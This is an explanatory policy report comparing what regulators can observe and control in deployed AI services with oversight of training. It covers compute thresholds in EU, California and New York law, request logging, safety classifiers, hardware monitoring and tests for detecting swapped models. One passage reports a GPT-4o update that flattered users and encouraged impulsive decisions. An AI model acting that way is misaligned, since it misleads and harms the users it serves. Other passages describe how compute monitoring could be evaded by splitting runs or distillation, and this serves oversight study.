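# What regulators can observe and control in a deployed AI model, compared with oversight of training

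## What happens when a trained model is served

Oversight of deployed AI covers a model once people are using it. Most rules so far concentrate on training, the earlier stage in which a company makes the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls current practice "a governance of training" because laws such as the EU AI Act attach duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, and those thresholds don't count computation used later. Deployment involves more companies and far more separate events than training.

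A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. Training sets the weights. The developer runs huge amounts of data through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output. Inference means using the finished weights to produce an answer, and serving means running inference for users. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often only part of a word. Answering does not change the weights, so the next user gets the same model. A developer may later train on stored conversations if its terms allow that. Since March 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not trained on data sent through its API, the interface for outside programs, unless the customer opts in.

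Training is one long job, usually run by a single company on machines gathered for the purpose, while serving consists of many very small jobs. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents an anonymised log of one hosting platform's traffic for the year to April 2026, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. Large developers handle more traffic than that. The Chinese company DeepSeek released figures for one day of serving its own models in early 2025, when they read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The tokens read are about six times the hosting platform's daily average. DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, assuming $2 per chip per hour, which implies roughly 1,800 chips.

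### The model and the system around it

Users usually interact with a product that combines a model's weights with instructions, filters, tools and an interface. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Much of the difference lies in safety classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers. Fable 5 includes them and Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Someone who studied only the weights would presumably learn very little about what customers can get out of either product.

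A system can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and rerouted to a less capable model. The company calls this rerouting a fallback. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. The new classifier reached Anthropic's apps and API on August 6, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were due to get it later (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*). So for a while the same product behaved differently depending on where the customer had bought access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same automatic rerouting of many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries in the later version.

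### The path of one request

When a request arrives, the service first checks the account, using a login for the chat app or a secret key for requests from other programs. Ansari surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business and found that all four can trace requests to an authenticated customer, though this falls short of the identity checks that banks must carry out. The account can also affect the answer. OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and applies separate protections to users it believes are under 18. The account check leaves a record of the account identifier, the arrival time and which entry point the request used.

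Next, the service picks a model, since one product name may cover several. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit wish of the user. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions took over. The model could also change in the middle of a chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing works "on a per-message basis" and that emotional or sensitive topics may move a conversation to another model temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI gave API customers direct access to particular versions, which made the choice of model more predictable for outside programs. The useful record is the identifier of the model that ran, because it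 may differ from the name the user picked.

The software then assembles the text that the model will read. The user's question is often a small part of it and comes after the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the product. The text may also include the earlier conversation, uploaded files, search results and saved notes about the user. Totals from Nixon and colleagues work out to an average of about 5,800 tokens read and 410 written per request. A log that kept only the user's last message would miss most of what the model read.

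Safety classifiers check this material too. On Fable 5 they run on every request and check everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger a block over words the user never typed. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens after a block. The system labels the blocked request with a category, such as cyber harm, biological harm or help with building a competing AI model, though some blocks have no category. It then either stops or passes the request to another model. In Anthropic's apps the switch is automatic by default and the user sees a notice, whereas API customers have to set it up themselves. For about an hour after a switch, the service stores which model should continue the conversation, along with a hash (a fingerprint computed from the text) but not the text itself.

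If nothing stops the request, the model starts to generate. Nixon and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, called prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt and keeps the intermediate results in memory. In the second, called decoding, it produces the answer token by token, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Decoding takes most of the time. DeepSeek's system averaged 20 to 22 tokens a second. One chip works on many people's requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measured 1,779 tokens a second per chip on recent Nvidia hardware, counting tokens both read and written, while each user received 50 tokens a second. An inspector in the data centre would therefore find no machine dedicated to a particular conversation. The log links a conversation to a machine by recording which running copy of the model handled the request and when it started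 and finished.

Many current models write a long chain of thought before the visible answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as a product of training, but the length of the chain also depends on settings that the company or customer chooses for each use. The computation a model may spend on a task is its inference budget, and Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that the same weights give qualitatively different results at different budgets. Consistent with this, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, where the vast majority of usage falls, and capability at the maximum, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Customers mostly can't see the chain of thought. Anthropic offers them a summary, and one of its classifier categories is for blocking requests for the raw text. Ansari notes that providers count reasoning tokens separately, so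 a customer can learn how much hidden reasoning took place without reading it.

A model's output is sometimes an instruction to a tool, such as to search the web, run code or open a file. Software outside the weights carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. OpenAI warns its customers that when a request uses a third party's tool server, that party's own policies apply to the data. In that case, the company that served the model may hold the instruction and the result, while the tool's operator knows how the tool carried out the instruction.

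Classifiers also check the answer as the model generates it, and Anthropic's can stop it partway. These stops are easy to count because each one is marked in the response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes them from refusals that the model writes itself, which are returned as ordinary text. A regulator who asked for the number of marked refusals would therefore get a count that excludes the ones the model wrote.

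The last steps are logging and billing, which start from much the same numbers. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5 declines a request in the cyber category and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. The response lists 535 input tokens and no output tokens for Fable 5, then 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens for Opus. It also names the model that answered, and each attempt is priced at its own model's rates. OpenAI keeps several kinds of records. Its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. Its "application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. Account, billing and usage data are a separate class. Some customers have approval to keep their content out of the abuse logs, so whether any text is kept, and for how long, depends on the contract.

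A log without text can still suggest what type of work a model is used for. The log that Nixon and colleagues published holds only identifiers, times and token counts, yet the models have recognisable profiles. MiniMax-M2.5, which customers use heavily for coding and automated tasks, takes in long prompts and returns short answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tends to take in shorter prompts and return longer answers. But these counts would hardly distinguish a programmer fixing a security hole from one exploiting it.

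### Agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many calls. A program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, carries out the action the model chooses, feeds back the result and calls the model again, until the task is finished or something stops it. Each call follows the path described above and may include its own hidden reasoning. According to Caparelli Piochi, a single task can involve hundreds of calls. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, are always on and have no obvious end point.

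A company therefore has to watch sequences of requests as well as single ones. A request to list the open ports on a server (the points where it accepts connections) is little cause for concern on its own, but may be significant as the fortieth step of a break-in. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and that can halt a task. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task running through the API stops. Reconstructing such a task afterwards is harder because, as Caparelli Piochi points out, its traces are scattered across calls, running copies of the model and tool outputs, and nobody retains them systematically.

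### Who holds the parts

The developer trains the model. The host owns or rents the computers that run it. The deployer, perhaps a bank or a hospital, builds it into a service, and the user types questions into that service. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI is developer, host and deployer when somebody opens ChatGPT, but when a bank builds an assistant on OpenAI's API, the bank is the deployer, so it writes the system prompt and knows who its customers are.

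Three arrangements cover most cases. In the simplest, the developer serves its own model, as DeepSeek did on the day described above.

In another arrangement, a company other than the developer serves the model. It may do so under an agreement with the developer, as Amazon and Google do with Claude, or without one if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Common serving software lets companies start serving published models quickly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that two widely used packages, SGLang and vLLM, could run DeepSeek's V4 Pro as soon as it was released. This kind of hosting can be widely dispersed. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace that offers more than 60 models on over 4,000 groups of machines around the world, with about 10,000 chips in total. The records used in the study give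 the time, model and token counts of each request, but no user content. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, more than half of the models were private ones that individual customers had uploaded, including versions they had retrained for themselves.

A user can also download the weights and run the model on their own machine. There is then no account to check, and no outside company handles the requests. Filters and logs exist only if the user installs them, which makes open-weight models hard to supervise.

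| Part | The developer serves the model | Another company serves it | The user runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Host has a copy, or the developer keeps control under a contract | User |
| Version and settings | Developer sets the range; deployer or user chooses within it | Host sets the range; deployer or user chooses within it | User |
| System prompt | Developer in its own app; deployer in products built on the API | Usually the deployer | User |
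| Filters | Developer; a deployer can add more | Developer, host or deployer, depending on the contract | User, if there are any |
| Tools | Developer, deployer and third parties | Host, deployer and third parties | User and third parties |
| Accounts | Developer knows its customers; deployer knows its own users | Host knows its customers; deployer knows its own users | None needed |
| Logs | Developer, with separate logs at the deployer | Host, deployer or both | User, if there are any |
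| Hardware | Developer or the cloud company it rents from | Host or the machine owners it rents from | User |

The middle column is less clear-cut because the company running the model may not own the logs. Ansari gives the example of Google's cloud, which stores the log of requests and answers for other developers' models in a database that belongs to the customer. A regulator who wanted to read those exchanges might have to ask the customer, here the bank, even though Google's computers generated the answers.

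### What it means to observe and to control

A regulator observes something first-hand when its own staff open an account, send requests and read the answers, or search a company's logs themselves. Otherwise it relies on what the company reports, such as a table of figures, an incident notice or a reply to a formal question. One test can yield both kinds of evidence. The text of an answer is first-hand evidence of how the system behaved, but the model name returned with it is a label from the serving company's software, so it counts as the company's report. Information about location is also the company's report. According to Ansari, the available records show which region received and routed a request, but do not prove which physical chip did the work.

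A regulator has direct control when it can make a change itself, for instance by shutting off a machine in its custody. Its control is indirect when it orders a company to make the change, such as blocking a category of request, closing an account or withdrawing a version. Regulators have indirect control over nearly everything along the request path, because developers, hosts and deployers control the settings.

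Ansari makes a similar division between monitoring, which produces evidence of what a system is doing; verification, which gives grounds to trust that evidence; and enforcement, which intervenes. Of the twenty mechanisms he lists, fifteen have some commercial version in use today, including token counts, output filters and off-switches. But companies built these tools for their own purposes rather than for regulators. He also finds that the tools are effective only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

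## What oversight of training can see

Training is much easier than deployment to supervise from outside. A regulator who knows which companies own or rent large clusters of chips, and roughly how long each cluster has been running one job, has most of the information that current laws use to classify AI models.

### Why a large run is hard to hide

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments have built rules around computing power. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. And the number of operations used in training can be measured and roughly tracks how capable the model will be.

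The chips usually also have to be close together, because they all work on the same set of weights and constantly exchange results over very fast connections. This is simplest inside one data centre. Few companies can afford such a setup. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), notes that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China.

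Timing also helps the regulator. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can estimate the total computation by then. No customer uses the model until training ends, and anyone exposed to it earlier is probably on the developer's own staff. Schwab and colleagues point out that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. One examination at this stage can therefore cover thousands of later products, at least for the properties that come from the weights.

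Most governments can't carry out that examination because the developers are in other countries. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. None outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom they cite, argues that such countries would do better to govern how companies deploy models.

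### A worked example

Engineers count computing work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where parameters are the model's weights. Processing one token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change takes about four more per weight.

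Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of data takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, floating-point operations (FLOP). If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic figure for Nvidia's H100, training on 16,000 chips takes about 65 days.

Serving a model skips the backward step, so it takes about 2 × parameters FLOP for each token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, which is two seconds of arithmetic on one chip and one 45-billionth of the training compute.

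The compute used to answer users adds up, though. Each token takes a third as much compute in serving as in training, so serving matches training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which here is 45 trillion. DeepSeek's servers read and wrote 776 billion tokens on the day in early 2025 described above. At that rate they would pass 45 trillion in 58 days, or somewhat later if the service saved work by reusing its results for repeated text. Over a popular model's life, serving can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

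These formulas are approximations. They assume that the model uses all of its weights for every token, but many current models use only a fraction of them. The formulas also leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text.

An inspector with access to the electricity meter would notice a job that keeps 16,000 chips busy for two months, but not a single two-second answer. A dangerous answer also takes about as much computation as a harmless one of the same length. An agent that processed 100 million tokens during a break-in would use 8 × 10^19 FLOP, one 450,000th of the computation in the training run. The yearly total for serving the model is large enough to detect, but it mostly reflects how popular the model is.

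### The thresholds and the duties attached to them

Three laws now on the books use training computation to decide which developers have extra duties.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Notice of the model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | None | None |
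| Documents for the regulator | Technical documentation on request | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use (large developers) | The same, plus a disclosure statement (large developers) |
| Published documents | Summary of training content | Transparency report; safety framework (large developers) | Transparency report; safety framework (large developers) |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

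The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

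At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the example model is well over the EU threshold and would cross it on about day 18 of the run. But under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two-week notification period can start as soon as it becomes known that the model will meet the condition. A developer that has booked 16,000 chips for 65 days presumably knows this beforehand, so the Commission could learn of the model before it exists.

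According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU requires technical documentation of a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Developers must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. A provider can argue in its notification to the Commission that its model doesn't belong in this group, and the Commission decides. When the enforcement powers took effect,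 Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The example model would fall short of the American thresholds. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. This developer would have to add another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the compute of the original run, before the model counted as a frontier model in California.

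A developer above the threshold doesn't have to tell California that it has started a training run. It must publish a transparency report before or at release, giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to include the amount of computation. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and must publish and follow a framework for managing such risk. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the main way California might learn about a powerful model before its release.

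New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that align it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not the models it is training. Both states also require incident reports, with different deadlines.

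Congress may override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Both texts are drafts, so neither displaces the state laws.

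The United States had a federal reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, and it also covered computing clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that speed could in theory finish the example run in 100 hours. In Ansari's view, the order showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, although nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company had something to hide.

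The same doubt applies to the current rules, since Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A regulator could at least compare estimates from the two methods in the Commission's guidelines, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the training hardware. The sum above from parameters and tokens uses the first method, and the second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the two estimates differed by a factor of five, the developer would need to explain why.

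### What hosts and hardware can reveal

Someone has to inspect the machines to check a developer's figure properly. Ansari sorts twenty hardware-level mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each from deployable now to speculative. Those ready for use mostly rely on existing records or ordinary administrative powers.

Cloud companies have the best records. They already track which chips a customer has, how long the chips have run, how they are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use, for billing and fraud detection. The example run would appear on the bill as 25 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, suggest that hosts add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. The host would not need to look at the customer's code or data. But one cloud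 company can't see what a customer does at another, and developers that own their machines, including some of the largest developers, don't appear in these records.

The pattern of activity on a group of chips can show whether they are training a model or serving one, which chip-hours alone can't. In training, thousands of chips run at a steady high load for weeks and exchange large amounts of data in step with each other. In serving, small groups of chips each run their own copy of the model, little data passes between the groups, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. A host can see much of this without reading anything the customer stores or sends.

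Ansari cites work in which classifiers used power consumption, network traffic and measures of activity inside the chips to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The test was to distinguish AI training from other computing, so the 95% can't be assumed to hold for distinguishing training from serving. Ansari writes that classifiers can currently make that distinction too, but gives no error rate.

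A classifier with 95% accuracy can also produce mostly false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose one job in 100 is a training run, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. A regulator interested only in very large runs could discard most of these false alarms by ignoring small jobs.

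Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise training as something else, so Ansari rates them as deployable now only where the customer cooperates. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and an analysis Ansari cites shows that its developers could in theory have hidden the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to find such a run.

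Splitting a training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the sites had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need much less exchange. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. For one of them, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The example model is forty times larger than the largest of these models, and it is unclear whether the methods can scale as fast as frontier models grow.

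The difference between training and serving may also shrink for ordinary technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and a program adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, so a host that sees only power and network use could easily mistake it for serving.

Electricity use is a less precise signal. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. At 700 watts per chip, the example run would draw about 11 MW before cooling. A meter can show that a site is busy, but climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw steady power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

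Meters built into the chips could in principle count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them, so a determined owner could probably defeat them. One estimate in the taxonomy is that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Until then, a regulator who distrusts the records can send inspectors to the data centre, but inspections take a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

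### What a complete record of training would leave out

Even if a regulator had a perfect record of the example run, including every chip-hour, all the data and the final weights, its information would start to go out of date as soon as the developer changed the model.

Small updates fall far below the computing thresholds. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to research that Ansari cites, so for the example model it would take less than 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In the EU, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For this model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 30 times as much as a typical fine-tune. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes. The Commission deliberately set this threshold high so that most businesses could adapt models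 without extra regulation. As a result, the AI Office will usually have no file on adapted versions, such as the retrained models that customers upload to hosting platforms.

California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. But large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

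The training record also omits product settings, such as the inference budget and the safeguards that separate Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5. Changing these settings doesn't add to the computation used to train the main model.

The record contains even less about actual use. A California transparency report lists the developer's intended uses, and the EU documentation covers intended tasks and acceptable-use policies. Developers write both before they know what customers will do. Hosts and deployers learn more about this later, but they are mostly outside these rules. New York's law, for instance, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so it does not cover a company that only hosts or deploys someone else's model.

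### Thresholds as a first filter

The best argument for a computing threshold is that the alternatives are harder to apply. A regulator can't test every model, and a developer needs to know early whether the rules cover it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate training computation before they start and that others can verify it afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also leaves universities, small companies and individual researchers alone. The article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer examination, with some way to update it. The Commission's guidelines similarly call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but the most suitable criterion at present.

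The total computation used in training doesn't predict particular abilities very well. More computation steadily reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but practical skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps result from how the tests score answers. Either way, a regulator who knows only the total still has to test the model to find out whether it can, for example, help someone build a weapon.

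Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that it goes out of date. The article cites research suggesting that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every nine months. If that rate has held, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in June 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, takes about 10^24 in December 2026, so a model with that capability can fall well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more computation, so more and more models exceed the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

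No single compute threshold fixes both problems. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would shorten the list of covered models but let through more of the small, efficient ones. Lowering it would have the opposite effect. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and to consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered.

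Developers can also plan around a threshold, for example by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A company could train a "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and sell a "student" that stays below. The EU partly addresses this by counting the computation used to generate artificial data. In California, a large developer that used the teacher internally would still have to send the state summaries of any risk assessments it made for that use, but it could sell the student without a transparency report. Critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, conclude that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

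That criticism is convincing against a law that relies on the threshold alone, but less so against one that has regulators use the number to decide whom to question first. The EU's approach is closer to the second kind than the two states' laws are, because a developer can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. To designate such a model, however, the Commission needs evidence that training totals can't provide, such as test results or information about how people use the model.

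## Checking which model is being served

Training produces a file of weights, and a hash of that file would identify it exactly. Customers of a hosted service never receive the file. They choose a product name, and the provider can change almost anything behind that name at any time. Test results for "GPT-4o" or "Claude Sonnet 4" therefore apply only to whatever was running on the day of the test. To rely on those results later, a regulator needs a way to check whether the same system is still running.

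### How a product changes under one name

The most obvious way a deployed model can change is through new weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. Each update involved further training, but the model's name stayed the same.

A host can also compress the weights by storing each one with fewer bits (quantization), which changes the model's answers slightly. The 400-billion-weight model from the training example takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 400 gigabytes at 8 bits, so it fits on about half as many chips. A host that charges by the token has a reason to do this without telling customers, or to swap in a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may send requests to another version because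 the right one is busy.

Routers and filters matter too, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 router and the biology classifier that Anthropic retrained in August 2026. So do instructions and settings. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, that left the weights alone but made the product worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

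- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model thought for less time. A notice in the product explained the change. Users complained, and the company reversed it on April 7.
- On March 26, an update meant to save computation introduced a bug. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software then kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
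- On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

None of this affected the API. An auditor who had bought API access and tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

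In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter users. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI attributes the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

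OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had used the old model, the new one, the new one with a changed system prompt, and the old one again, all under the on-screen name GPT-4o.

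OpenAI's own checks had mostly looked good before the launch. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead.

Outsiders had much less information. OpenAI had claimed that the GPT-4o update improved the model's intelligence and personality, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The company later acknowledged that it hadn't proactively announced the update and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Users noticed the flattery anyway, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the team knew about the problem.

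Someone who had saved a large sample of ChatGPT's answers before April 24 could probably have shown by April 25 that the model had changed. They would have needed a separate test for flattery to show that it had gotten worse. The expert testers' doubts and the new reward signal became public only when OpenAI published its full account on May 2.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Between August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers even though Anthropic hadn't deliberately changed the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve the models.

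| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; main fix on September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Wrongly configured Google chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus; to September 2 for Sonnet |
| Compiler | A bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Haiku fix on September 4, Opus 3 fix on September 12 |

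The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. The fault affected few requests made through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

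Anthropic had trouble finding the faults even with full access to its own servers. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

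Some symptoms were obvious to anyone who saw them, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The routing fault would have been very hard to notice before August 29, when complaints jumped. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September. On September 9, five weeks after the routing fault began, its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gave dates for two of the faults and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. The full explanation came on September 17. An inspector who tested Sonnet 4 only through Amazon or Google would probably have seen a normal product the whole time.

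### How many answers a test needs

An outside tester can't look inside the servers but can send the same questions to two sources and compare the answers. A single answer proves little, because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the tester has to compare how often each source gives each answer.

Suppose the declared model answers a certain question with A 60% of the time, and a substitute does so 50% of the time. The tester wants a 5% significance level, meaning that an honest host fails the test 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that the test catches a real substitution 80% of the time. The number of answers needed from each source is roughly

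n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

which comes to 384, or about 390 with a more exact formula. At a few cents for hundreds of short answers, that is easy.

If the host sends only 5% of its traffic to the substitute, it answers A 59.5% of the time, so the gap between the two sources is half a percentage point instead of ten. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap one-twentieth the size takes about 400 times as many answers, or about 150,000 from each source.

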